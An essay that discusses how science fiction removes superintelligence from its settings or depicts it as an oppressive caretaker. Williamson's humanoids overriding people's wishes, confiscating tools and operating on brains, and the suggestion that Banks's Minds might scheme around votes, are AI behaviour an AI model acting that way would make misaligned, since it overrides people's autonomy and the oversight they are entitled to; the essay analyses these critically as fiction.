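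Case is less secure than he seems. The merged AI is still there, stronger than before, and his life goes on as usual only because the AI doesn't want to change it. In Gibson's sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), the AI has split into parts that act like gods and take an interest in people again.

Banks imagined something similar in *Look to Windward*. Some of the Chelgrians have Sublimed and, unusually, have stayed in touch. They run a heaven for their people's dead, so they still give a little attention to those they left behind, as Kurzweil thought Samantha should. After a civil war that the Culture helped cause, the Sublimed Chelgrians refuse to let the war dead in until somebody has avenged them, so the living send a grieving soldier to kill billions of people on a Culture Orbital.

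## Settings where superintelligence is impossible, banned or long gone

In a departure ending, the superintelligence leaves in the last few pages. Writers can also remove it before the story begins by inventing a world where superintelligence is impossible or banned, or where the last thinking machines left centuries ago. This is the most thorough option in Vinge's "bag of tricks", but they still have to explain why nobody builds a superintelligence for thousands of years.

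### A galaxy that limits thought

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) gives a physical reason why superintelligence is impossible in some places. Its galaxy has four concentric zones, and a mind's maximum intelligence depends on which zone it is in. In the Unthinking Depths around the galactic core, no real intelligence is possible, so a crew that drifts in becomes too stupid to fly out again. The Slow Zone, which includes Earth, allows human thought but only limited AI, and nothing there travels faster than light. The Beyond, further out, allows easy faster-than-light travel and machines cleverer than people. The outermost zone, the Transcend, belongs to the Powers, superhuman minds whose activities nobody else understands. A civilisation that becomes a Power moves there, which resembles Subliming except that the Powers are still in the galaxy.

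In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superintelligent Powers can arise only in the Transcend, the outermost region of the galaxy. Human researchers at its edge open an ancient archive and wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which starts absorbing whole civilisations. One ship escapes with a group of children and a weapon against the Blight. It flees inwards to a planet at the bottom of the next region, the Beyond. Doglike creatures live there in packs and fight with medieval weapons. The Blight can't operate at full strength that far down, so it has to send a fleet.

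A second Power, called Old One, wants to know what the humans released. It rebuilds a man named Pham Nuwen from the wreckage of a spaceship and uses him as its agent. When the Blight kills it, Old One puts what it knows into Pham's head. Pham is more or less an artificial person, and Old One needs him because he can go where a Power can't. Most stories in which a machine sends humans on a mission leave readers wondering why it didn't build an artificial person instead.

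Superintelligence is impossible in the Slow Zone, so Vinge doesn't need a ban that rivals might break. Anyone who wants to build a superintelligence can travel outwards, but they then leave the part of the galaxy where the humans have their adventure. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praised the setting as skilfully designed to leave room for human-scale action. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, noted that this war story follows refugees, the sort of people Powers at war would normally crush without noticing. Vinge told Blaschke that the zones were a gimmick and "a very tunable restriction on progress". He could have fast ships and fairly clever computers in one chapter and cannons in the next by moving the characters.

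The zones make Vinge's story somewhat less plausible. Light from distant stars shows that atoms there behave as they do here, and nothing suggests that physics changes on the way to the galactic core. It is also odd that the Slow Zone permits a human brain but not a machine that does the same job, since both are physical objects. When McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked why we see no advanced aliens, which the zones would explain, Vinge replied that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

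The novel does show what people lose without clever machines. Pham stops the Blight and saves the rest of the galaxy by setting off the weapon, which pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. Thousands of civilisations are suddenly inside the zone where Vinge placed Earth. The technology they depended on stops working, and trillions of people die.

### People who never find out about the zones

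The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place tens of thousands of years earlier, entirely within the Slow Zone. Its characters don't know that the zones exist, only that people tried for a very long time to build real AI and never managed it. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay published by Tor.com, pointed out how unusual it is for a big space opera to keep its ships slower than light and let technological progress run out. At the end of the novel, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the surviving spacefarers choose the wrong direction for their next journey, away from the region where their machines could have become much cleverer.

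To people inside the Slow Zone, Vinge's invented physics would look like an ordinary failure to build superintelligence. Vinge took that possibility seriously outside fiction. In his later notes on the Singularity, he wrote that the strongest argument against it was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise the parts. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. For a computer that does a million operations a second, the logarithm is six. Software twice as good would need a logarithm of twelve, or a trillion operations a second. Doubling the effectiveness again would take a trillion times as much hardware.

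A law like this would also keep humans in charge without a ban, but someone would still want the work that intelligent machines could have done. The villains of *A Deepness in the Sky* get it from slaves, whom they infect with a disease that makes them obsessive specialists and use as living components of a computer system. Frank Herbert's *Dune* had already met the same demand in a more respectable way.

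### The Butlerian Jihad

*Dune* (1965) begins about ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt in which humanity destroyed its computers and robots and adopted a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." An old woman explains the reason to the hero, Paul Atreides. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people who owned machines enslaved them. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* stressed that the rebels feared the ruling class that controlled the machines more than the machines themselves. The prequels by Frank Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson changed the revolt into a war against a computer that had conquered humanity.

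Trained people now do the machines' work. Mentats memorise, calculate and advise. The Navigators of the Spacing Guild take a drug called spice, found on only one planet, and use the foresight it gives them to steer starships safely. The women of the Bene Gesserit order control their own bodies down to the chemistry and run a breeding programme that spans generations.

Popular Science judged that the ban on thinking machines in Dune let Herbert skip far-future AI and concentrate on power, gender and the structure of society. The plot also depends on the ban. Paul's father employs a Mentat, Thufir Hawat, to find the traitor in his household, and the enemy leads Hawat to suspect Paul's mother instead of the real traitor, the family doctor. A superintelligence loyal to the family would almost certainly have caught the doctor before he could betray them. Leaving out computers has also kept the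 novel from dating, because, as the Ukrainian magazine Focus observed in October 2026, science fiction ages fastest where its predicted future failed to arrive.

Herbert's own books show people breaking the rule. The glossary of *Dune* describes two planets, Ix and Richese, as supreme in machine culture and says they escaped the worst of the Jihad. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the ruler of the known universe secretly records his journals on an Ixian machine. He knows that the Ixians have considered building a self-improving weapon that would hunt down all life. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), Ixian machines can steer ships between the stars, which breaks the Guild's monopoly. In the television series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024), set much closer to the Jihad, the Sisterhood that becomes the Bene Gesserit secretly uses a thinking machine to plan its breeding programme.

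### Whether a ban could last ten thousand years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge gave *Dune* as an example of a fictional ban and argued that no such ban would work. Because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Years later, he said in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* that governments would find it very hard to block the Singularity, short of blowing up the world, and that he found it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert it.

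A ban that has to last for millennia needs an extremely low rate of failure. The table gives the chance that a ban is still intact after a century and after the ten thousand years between the Jihad and *Dune*, assuming a fixed chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can shut down.

| Chance of an irreversible breach each year | Ban still intact after 100 years | Ban still intact after 10,000 years |
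|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

A ban that looks solid for a century can therefore be almost certain to fail over ten thousand years. Assuming a fixed yearly chance of failure is a simplification, since a taboo may weaken as people forget the reason for it, or strengthen as they forget how to build the machines. Small violations don't count as failures if somebody finds and destroys the machine in time.

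Vinge's argument has a gap, though, because it depends on a "someone else" whom the law doesn't reach. If the ban covers everybody, that person has to cheat in secret, and the advantage has to be big enough to be worth the risk. Herbert's setting lowers the temptation to cheat in two ways that I find fairly convincing as world-building.

 

In the Dune novels, Mentats and Navigators already do much of what the forbidden machines would do, so a secret computer gives its owner less of an advantage than it would in other settings. The Guild controls all interstellar travel, and a noble house with illegal machines couldn't take them to war without buying passage from the organisation those machines would put out of business. Humanity also has no alien rivals who could exploit the ban.

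Real taboos suggest that a ban lasts longer when obeying it takes little sacrifice. Jews and Muslims have kept their rules against pork for many centuries, and those rules demand little. Medieval Christians also banned lending at interest, but obeying meant giving up profit, and bankers soon disguised interest as fees for changing currency. The churches eventually dropped most of the ban. A ban on machines that win wars looks much more like the one on interest. Herbert seems to have agreed, because his Guild loses its monopoly when Ix starts to sell something better. So Vinge is probably right that such a ban would not last ten thousand years, though his argument is much weaker against one that only has to last a few decades.

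### The robots Asimov put in afterwards

Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories, which began to appear in 1942, have no robots. The mathematician Hari Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire of some twenty-five million inhabited worlds and works out humanity's future with a pocket calculating pad. Asimov was writing stories about intelligent, well-meaning robots during the same years, but he set them in a separate future.

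Asimov joined his Foundation and robot stories in the 1980s. In the author's note to *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he admitted that when the first Foundation story appeared he had no idea he was starting a series, let alone one he would later unify with his robot stories. So the original galaxy has no robots because he was writing a different kind of story, and he added every in-story explanation for their absence decades later.

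*The Robots of Dawn* (1983) and *Robots and Empire* (1985) give the main reason Asimov's later galaxy has so few robots. The first people to settle other planets took robots along, lived in great comfort and stopped expanding. A second wave of settlers went without robots and filled the galaxy. This explanation works fairly well for the first few centuries, but much less well for some twenty thousand years and millions of worlds. At least one planet, Solaria, keeps its robots throughout, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) about twelve hundred people live there among huge numbers of them. Asimov conveniently makes the Solarians recluses who want nothing from anyone, so they don't compete with other worlds.

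The merger also changes what the older books mean. In *Prelude to Foundation*, the man who urges Seldon to develop his science turns out to be R. Daneel Olivaw, the robot Trevize later meets on the Moon. Olivaw is also running the empire, disguised as its chief minister. In the original trilogy, people save civilisation by their own cleverness, but after *Prelude* the reader knows that a benevolent machine started the project.

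Asimov accidentally arrived at a better answer to Vinge than Herbert's. Daneel can adjust people's minds, lives for millennia, and cares what happens to humanity. Asimov never described him closing laboratories, but a guardian like that could keep a galaxy free of rival machines far more reliably than a commandment could. This answer still leaves the galaxy with a superhuman machine, Daneel himself.

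### Robots who left politely

In Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), the robots leave human society by choice, not because of a war, a law or a change in physics. On a moon called Panga, factory robots unexpectedly became conscious. People offered them a place in society as free citizens, but they declined because they wanted to see the wilderness, which nobody had designed. The humans promised not to follow them. About two centuries later, a monk named Dex, who travels from village to village serving tea and listening to people's troubles, goes into the forest and meets a robot called Mosscap, which has come to ask what people need.

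In the robots' absence, Chambers's human society has learned to manage on its own, so nobody is waiting to be rescued when a kind machine finally arrives. Mosscap is not a superintelligence, and Dex is comfortable and respected but still unhappy, a problem that even a Mind could not solve through intelligence. In the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), many of the people Mosscap asks want only small favours and repairs.

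The promise on Panga needs almost no enforcement because it protects the robots' freedom, and breaking it would mean hunting them down after they had asked to be left alone. But it wouldn't stop somebody from building new robots. Chambers includes some obstacles to that, since nobody knows why the old ones woke up and Panga has given up the kind of industry that used them, but no rival who would profit from starting again. Panga has one peaceful society, which has also handed half its land back to nature, and hardly any competition of the sort Vinge described. Chambers also writes little about what people went through when their workforce left. The story is a gentle one about two people on a road, and a famine in the backstory would have made the robots' choice much harder to admire.

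### The far future most readers know

These are some of the most honoured books in the genre. *Dune* shared the Hugo Award for best novel in 1966, the same year *Foundation* won a special Hugo for best series of all time. *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the best novel award in 1993, and Chambers won for best novella in 2022. Reason wrote that *Foundation* and *Dune* were once the most popular science fiction epics, and that both were about people more or less like us, thousands of years from now. It also wrote that many leading writers had since become unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead because they expected technology to change too much.

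Together, those two observations mean that writers who take superintelligence seriously often stop before the far future, and many of those who continue remove it from the setting first. Banks is the main exception. A reader who knows the year 10,000 mainly from Herbert and early Asimov has seen emperors, traders, priests and generals, and might easily take this as a forecast that people will still make the big decisions, when it is really a condition of the story.

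These books have very little to offer on aligned AI, though *Dune* offers the most. Its warning about people who own thinking machines applies quite well to a machine that is aligned only in the narrow sense of doing whatever its owner wants, but not to a benevolent one, which would presumably refuse to help its owner enslave anybody. Herbert's characters never have to decide whether to trust a benevolent machine, because their ancestors destroyed all the thinking machines.

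## Why stories about AI-run utopias take place at their edges

Herbert and Vinge kept superintelligence out of the places where their characters live. Banks left his Minds in charge of a happy society but set most of his novels outside it. In 2011 he told the Scottish newspaper The Courier that "you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia", so his stories take place on outer planets that are more like our own world.

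Banks had been less certain earlier. In a 1990 interview for the British science fiction magazine Vector, Andy Sawyer asked him whether anything interesting can happen in a utopia. Banks answered that people there would still have heartbreak, unrequited love and failed ambitions, and that a writer could use all of these. He set his stories at the "outside edge" of the Culture because the things he wanted to write about happened there. He thought that if its secret service was the most interesting thing he could find in the Culture, that probably showed his own failings as a writer.

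When *Matter* came out in 2008, Iain M. Banks told the science fiction website io9 that nearly all the Culture's business is "totally, boringly peaceful" and that he picks the grisly parts because they make the most vivid stories. He could have written a kind of campus novel set on an Orbital, full of anguished relationships, but he expected it to bore both him and his readers. He attributed his love of big explosions to *Thunderbirds*, a children's puppet series.

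If utopias contain no good stories, every writer has to set stories at the edge, but if Banks simply liked explosions, another writer could set a novel inside the utopia. Banks gave a more serious reason for his preference when he told Jude Roberts that violent people are the ones a society needs to understand, because it has to deal with them. He thought understanding ordinary people might be rewarding but wasn't particularly urgent.

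### Heroes who don't belong

The hero of *Consider Phlebas*, the first published Culture novel, is an enemy of the Culture. Bora Horza Gobuchul can alter his body to impersonate other people, and he spies for the Idirans, a warlike and very religious species. He doesn't share their faith, but he fights for them because he thinks the Culture has surrendered to its machines and he wants to be on the side of living things. Banks told the literary magazine Structo (2010) that he thought an enemy would make an interesting protagonist. According to Roberts's interview, he tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains, at least at the start.

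Making the hero an enemy of the Culture also means that Horza can't ask a Mind to rescue him, because he is hunting one and the others are trying to stop him. This let Banks fill the book with chases, shipwrecks and an enormous train crash. Because Horza opposes the Culture, newcomers to the series hear the case against it before they see much of how its citizens live. Banks told io9 that sceptical characters keep the books from getting preachy, and that novels that only praised the Culture would bore people.

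*Matter* takes place mostly on a Shellworld, a hollow artificial planet with many levels inside. The Sarl, who live on one level, have a king and a nobility. A trusted friend murders the king. One of the king's sons stays at court, not knowing who did it. The other saw the murder and runs away to find their sister, who left home years ago and became an agent of Special Circumstances. Several more advanced species supervise the Sarl, and the Culture is near the top of this hierarchy.

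Banks told io9 that the Sarl know where they stand, and that in a sense they have the more rewarding life because they still have something important to accomplish, while the most advanced civilisations have "nothing more of true substance to win". The remark is odd, given that he told Structo he couldn't understand anyone who wouldn't want to live in the Culture. But it makes sense as advice about plots, because a Sarl prince has a throne to lose and a Culture citizen doesn't.

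*Inversions* (1998) is set furthest from the Culture. It takes place entirely on a planet with kings and torturers, and its narrators have never heard of the Culture. Readers have to infer that two of the characters probably come from it.

The opening of *The Player of Games* suggests that Banks could have set a good domestic novel about shame entirely within the Culture. Gurgeh is at home on his Orbital, famous and bored, when a drone tempts him to cheat so that he might win a game more perfectly than anyone in the Culture has before. He then lives in fear that people will find out. Nobody can take away his house or his income, but he could lose his reputation, which is one of the few things a person in the Culture can't get by asking. Banks uses the cheating only to set up the drone's blackmail, which sends Gurgeh to Azad.

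### The visitor who brings a weapon

*Look to Windward* comes closest to being a novel about life in the Culture. Much of it takes place on Masaq', an Orbital with about fifty billion inhabitants, according to Kirkus Reviews. Ziller, a composer, left his home planet, Chel, because he hates its caste system. He goes sightseeing with Kabe, another alien resident of the Orbital. They visit extreme sports sites and discuss whether danger means anything when the Mind in charge, known as the Hub, could rescue everyone.

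In her review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), the critic Abigail Nussbaum admired the sights in the chapters that show the utopia most directly, but by the third or fourth conversation in them she began to wish that Banks would get to the point. Kirkus Reviews called the whole book "too amorphous to fully satisfy".

The tension comes from Quilan, a visiting Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the civil war that the Culture accidentally started. He has supposedly come to persuade Ziller to go home, but his real mission is to destroy the Hub, which would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. His superiors have made him forget the mission in case a Mind reads his thoughts, and he remembers it bit by bit. Nussbaum felt growing dread as Quilan got closer to succeeding, mixed with disbelief, because the Culture must have anticipated the attack.

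It had, and the Hub has its own reasons for meeting him. It fought in the Idiran war, in which its twin died. Eight hundred years later, the light from two stars that the Idirans blew up reaches Masaq' a few weeks apart. The Hub has commissioned a symphony from Ziller for when the second light arrives, and it intends to end its life at that moment, after making sure nobody who depends on it will be hurt. It takes Quilan with it. Meanwhile, a Culture citizen who discovers the plot sets out to warn everyone, but he dies almost at once and affects nothing.

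So nearly all the suspense in this novel comes from Chel or from an old war. The Hub's grief also began in that war, but it has become part of life on the Orbital, and the Hub's greater intelligence doesn't seem to help with it. On his website, Iain Banks named his favourite part, a conversation in a small spacecraft where the Hub tells Ziller what it was like to kill and to die. At the end, the Hub's avatar lights Ziller's pipe with a flame from its fingertip. Nobody in the scene is in danger or trying to win anything, which counts against the claim that a utopia gives a writer nothing to write about.

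### Guided tours

Older writers usually described a perfect society through a visitor. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), the traveller Raphael Hythloday describes an island where he has lived. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, where his host, a doctor, explains the new economy to him at length. William Morris disliked Bellamy's future and replied with *News from Nowhere* (1890), whose narrator wakes in an England without money or government and travels up the Thames.

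Showing a utopia through a visitor is practical because the visitor can ask whatever the reader wants to know. But a tour has little plot, so Bellamy and Morris had to add one. Bellamy added a love story and a nightmare in which the hero is back in 1887. Morris's narrator becomes fond of a woman called Ellen, then fades from his new friends' sight and wakes up in his own time. In both books the strongest feeling comes from the possibility of losing the good society, and readers feel it because they know the society the narrator came from.

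Banks used guests too, but he gave them stronger motives. Kabe is a curious, polite guest of the old kind, but Quilan has come to kill people. *Surface Detail* (2010) begins with a rich man murdering Lededje Y'breq, a young woman he legally owns. She wakes up in a new body on a Culture ship, learns that nobody can own her any more, and decides to go back for revenge. In the novella *The State of the Art*, the guests are from the Culture. Their ship visits Earth in 1977, and one crew member likes the place so much that he decides to stay and give up his body's enhancements.

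*Star Trek* stories also mostly take place outside the utopia, although people govern its Earth and computers only assist them. Earth no longer has war, poverty or money, so the series follows the crew of a starship. In a 1994 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, which is set on a remote space station, the commander complains that his superiors on Earth look out of the window and see paradise, where it is easy to be a saint.

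The episodes that do stay on Earth often bring in trouble from elsewhere. In a two-part story from 1996, an admiral tries to seize power because he is afraid of shape-changing infiltrators. In "Family" (1990), from *The Next Generation*, Picard goes home to his brother's vineyard in France after an alien enemy has taken control of his mind. His trauma comes from space, but the brothers also end up fighting in the mud over a long-standing jealousy that could arise in any society.

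### Goose, toothache and tennis

In December 1943, George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, tried to explain why the tours are so dull. His example of convincing happiness in the essay, "Can Socialists Be Happy?", was the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who enjoy Christmas because for once they have enough to eat. He found a "watery melancholy" in Morris's citizens, who have everything they need.

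Orwell pointed out that even Jonathan Swift, a brilliant satirist, made his ideal society of wise horses dreary. Christian writers described Hell in detail but fell back on words like "bliss" for Heaven. Orwell concluded that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. He thought most inventors of utopias were like a man with a toothache who believes happiness means not having one.

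Setting a story at the edge of a utopia does more than provide conflict. The misery next door also makes the utopia more attractive by contrast, as hunger does for the Cratchits' dinner. In Banks's novels, a Culture ship where nobody owns anybody might seem merely pleasant to a lifelong citizen, but it means more to Lededje, who has just been someone's property.

But Orwell was criticising pictures of permanent and complete happiness. The Culture doesn't offer that, since its people still get their hearts broken and one of its Minds wants to die. His argument makes a novel about perfect bliss look hopeless, but it is a much weaker objection to a novel about a very good society where happiness still comes and goes.

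In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quoted a summary of *Walden Two* (1948), B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, choose their jobs, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each sentence of the summary sounded to him like an improvement for most people, yet he pictured fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. A summary doesn't need suspense, so the lack of a plot can't be the only reason people dislike utopias.

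Karnofsky proposed that utopias tend to sound homogeneous and alien, and also dull because they lack challenges. A writer has to show some particular way of life, and most readers wouldn't choose it. Karnofsky suspected that people from a thousand years ago would recoil from a description of our own world, although it is probably much better than theirs. When he asked several hundred people to rate various utopias on a five-point scale, none averaged as high as four. The highest-rated one promised wealth and the freedom to do almost anything, and hardly described how anyone lived. But a utopia that vague is hard to picture and so not very compelling, and adding detail makes it start to sound like Skinner's.

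He thought *Star Trek* and the Culture were probably the most successful utopias today, and noticed that most of their action happens in non-utopian surroundings. His own argument suggests why this helps. The Culture resembles the vague utopia that people liked best, because its citizens can do more or less as they please and readers can imagine themselves doing whatever they enjoy. If Banks had followed one family for an ordinary year, he would have had to specify how they spent their days, which would have put off some readers. Setting the action at the Culture's edge let him leave daily life there vague while describing other things, such as a torture chamber, in detail.

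### Oats and mammoths

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin disputed the assumption that a story needs a fight. *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986) begins with prehistoric people, who in most places lived mainly on plants. Gathering oats kept everyone alive, but the mammoth hunters came home with a better story, and everyone else became a minor character in it. Le Guin argued that the first human tool was probably a container for carrying food home, and that a novel can be like a bag, holding people and things in relation to each other. Conflict may be one of those relations, she wrote, but "the reduction of narrative to conflict is absurd".

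Le Guin admitted that it is hard to tell a gripping tale about husking oats. She added that she had never called it impossible.

Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) sets about half its chapters inside a utopia, on Anarres, a poor moon whose settlers live without government or private property. These chapters show a schoolroom, a hungry winter, labour postings that separate couples, and a physicist whose jealous colleague blocks his work. The physicist's troubles are political and domestic, and they arise within the utopia. But Anarres is short of food and has no superintelligence to grow more, so its people face many obstacles that people in Iain M. Banks's Culture do not.

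Ursula K. Le Guin's *Always Coming Home* (1985) is mostly a collection of recipes, poems, plays and family histories from the Kesh, a peaceful people in a far-future California. A network of self-governing computers called the City of Mind collects information about everything, shares it with anyone who asks, and otherwise leaves people alone. Yet the longest continuous story in the book follows a woman who leaves the Kesh, lives for years among her father's warlike people and then comes home. Le Guin also set her long narrative at the edge of the utopia, although she surrounded it with hundreds of pages about life inside it.

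Her argument therefore holds against The Courier's version of Banks. A writer can set a book inside a utopia and find readers for it, though this isn't easy, because there is less suspense to work with.

### What happens at home

Banks chose episodes for their vividness, so they are a poor sample of life in the Culture. The Idiran war lasted forty-eight years, about half of one per cent of the Culture's nine-thousand-year history, but it dominates one novel and still troubles the characters in another. Special Circumstances employs a tiny fraction of the population but appears in nearly every book. Misfits are common too. A reader who knew the Culture only through Horza, Zakalwe, Gurgeh and Ziller might conclude that anyone with an interesting mind finds it dull or objectionable, but only Gurgeh grew up there.

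Ordinary days are much rarer in the novels. They show very little of how children learn, or why they bother, when a Mind can answer any question. They show few amateur choirs or painters, although Banks told Roberts that creativity matters a great deal in the Culture. People there create things for their own satisfaction, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. A novel about someone living with that knowledge would not need a war, but the most important artist in the series, Ziller, comes from outside the Culture.

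Politics also happens mostly offstage. Iain M. Banks never built a Culture novel around a vote, though his essay on the Culture explains how voting works. Any citizen can call a vote on any subject at any time, everyone affected by the result can take part, and the Hub or another machine usually carries out the decision. Karin Kross observed in *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) that the essay could set out his ideas directly because it didn't need an interesting plot.

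This omission matters more than the missing choirs because it concerns who is in charge. Suppose the people of Masaq' voted for something the Hub thought foolish. The Hub, which runs their world and knows most of them better than their friends do, might obey, argue, or quietly arrange for the next vote to go the other way. Banks told Structo that the Minds are in a sense in control, and that he "wouldn't put it past the blighters" to scheme behind the scenes. In stories set on the outer planets, he never had to decide how far the Minds would go at home.

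## Total care by machines shown as a dystopia

The Culture novels show little of ordinary life under the Minds. Other writers have made life under such machines their main subject and portrayed it as a nightmare. Their stories depict total care, in which machines meet every human need and prevent every harm. The help itself is the threat, and the hero is trying to escape it, so the writer doesn't have to explain why the machine doesn't save him.

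E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) and the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) are probably the best-known stories that show total care by machines as a dystopia. In each, the care comes with something almost anyone would hate. Forster's machine wears out after people have forgotten how to mend it. Williamson's robots operate on the brains of the unhappy, and the spaceship in *WALL-E* lets its passengers grow weak while its autopilot obeys an order almost seven centuries old. If part of a story's objection to the care remains when a reader imagines it without that feature, it may be an objection to care itself. Otherwise, the story is a warning about bad care.

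### A room with buttons

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room that the Machine supplies with air, light, food and music. Buttons bring a hot bath, clothing or literature. Vashti, the main character, gives ten-minute lectures on music to an audience she sees only on a screen. She knows several thousand people this way but can't bear to have one of them touch her. In the passage that HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (2)* reprints, she is only frightened of the tunnel outside her door, but she tells her son Kuno that she isn't well. An enormous apparatus then drops from the ceiling, lays a thermometer on her heart and cools her forehead.

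The Machine provides for people much as a building serves its tenants. It is not a superintelligence, and Forster gave little sign that it has a mind. Human committees still issue its rules, although nobody understands the whole Machine any more.

The authorities also kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, since an athlete would be miserable in such a room. They punish serious offenders with Homelessness, which means putting them out on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill them. Kuno climbs up there anyway, through an old ventilation shaft and without a permit. He sees hills and sky, but then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, drags him back with its long white tubes.

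In the following years the authorities abolish the respirators people needed to visit the surface, and the Machine becomes an object of worship. Then small things start to go wrong. When Vashti complains that something is spoiling her music, a committee promises to forward her complaint in its turn. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) points out that people already accepted "good enough" in everything, so they get used to smelly bath water and faulty poetry too. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* relates that the authorities finally admit the Mending Apparatus itself has broken. The air and light fail, and people crowd into the tunnels and die there. Kuno reaches his mother, Vashti, and tells her that he has met people living on the surface. Kuno and Vashti die with the rest, and the surface people are left to start again.

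If the Mending Apparatus in "The Machine Stops" had never broken, Vashti would have gone on lecturing for the rest of her life. Fragility is still a serious objection, even to a much cleverer machine. A superintelligence could repair itself, but it might leave, as Samantha does in *Her*. Theodore can still cook and go to work the next morning, while Vashti's neighbours can't breathe without the Machine. A kind machine that foresaw this would keep some farms, workshops and engineers going in case it failed, so fragility is a reason to improve the care.

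Even if the Machine never broke down, its rulers would still kill strong babies and exile dissenters, so the reader has to set that aside too. The story would then still have a woman who is content most of the time but sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly. The Machine refuses because the death rate may not exceed the birth rate. The story would also still have Kuno's complaint that people have lost their sense of space. He regains his by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he can physically feel what "near" and "far" mean.

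A gentler Machine could satisfy Kuno by giving him a permit and boots to go outside. Vashti is the harder case because she would never ask for the permit. She has never needed to deal with anything outside her room, so everything outside it frightens her. Letting people refuse care doesn't help someone if that care has left them unable to want anything else.

### "To Serve and Obey"

"With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. In the story, Underhill struggles to sell clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new showroom full of small, graceful black robots called humanoids. A sign in the window gives their directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One of the humanoids greets him by name, having read the business cards inside his case.

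The humanoids take over by sending a robot to every home on a free trial and asking people to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. The bank stops lending to Underhill. He drives home so upset that he runs a stop light, and the police officer who catches up with him is a humanoid. It explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. One great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all the robots. When Underhill insists he would rather take care of himself, a humanoid answers that this is impossible under their Prime Directive.

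In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids take away anything a person could get hurt with, including Underhill's tools. His daughter Gay, who hoped to be a great musician, gives up music because she will never play as well as the humanoids do. They operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, is the inventor of the humanoids. According to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, he explains that they made people on Wing IV miserable, and that by then it was too late to stop them. He had made them unstoppable on purpose, because one of his discoveries had led to a war that ruined his planet and he wanted robots that no violent or greedy person could use for his own ends. Sledge and Underhill try and fail to destroy the humanoids' brain on Wing IV with a beam. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back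 cheerful and no longer knows that he made them. Underhill assures them that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. They drive him home, where he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

Without the compulsion and the surgery, this would be a very different story. On the first evening, while dinner is late, Underhill repairs a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails. He whistles while he works, which he never does at the office. If the humanoids let him refuse their help, he could keep making repairs like this. He would still lose the agency, since nobody would buy his androids, but it was close to bankruptcy before the humanoids came. He had taken it over from his wife's alcoholic father, though he had wanted to build power plants.

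Gay might give up music even if the humanoids didn't look after her. Nobody forbids her to play, but she stops because the humanoids play better. Her loss involves less force than any other in the story, but it also has little to do with care. A robot that gave concerts and never cooked a meal or guarded anyone would have discouraged her just as much.

### Kind robots or a badly written rule

The humanoids can look like machines following a badly written rule. Their directive is to serve, obey and guard people, but Sledge didn't specify which instruction takes priority when they conflict. In practice the humanoids always put safety first, so they obey people only until somebody wants to do something risky, such as driving or carpentry. The nine-word directive sets no lower limit on what counts as harm and doesn't mention freedom.

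The humanoids are arguably benevolent too. They punish nobody and want nothing for themselves. One tells Underhill, "We exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind." If a good life consists of feeling happy and staying alive, Sledge is better off after his operation, and readers who shudder at him are being squeamish. A philosopher who thought only pleasure was good in itself would have some trouble explaining what was wrong with the operation.

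But the humanoids' conduct fits the bad rule better. A machine that cared about happiness would relax some precautions when it saw that they made people miserable. It would return the hammer to Underhill despite the risk of a bruised thumb, because he would start whistling again. The humanoids instead keep every precaution and change the people, as one would expect if they put safety first and treated unhappiness as a fault to repair afterwards. They must be aware of the misery, because their brain knows what happens on many worlds. Most people think that running one's own life is part of a good life, and on that view the humanoids aren't pursuing people's good.

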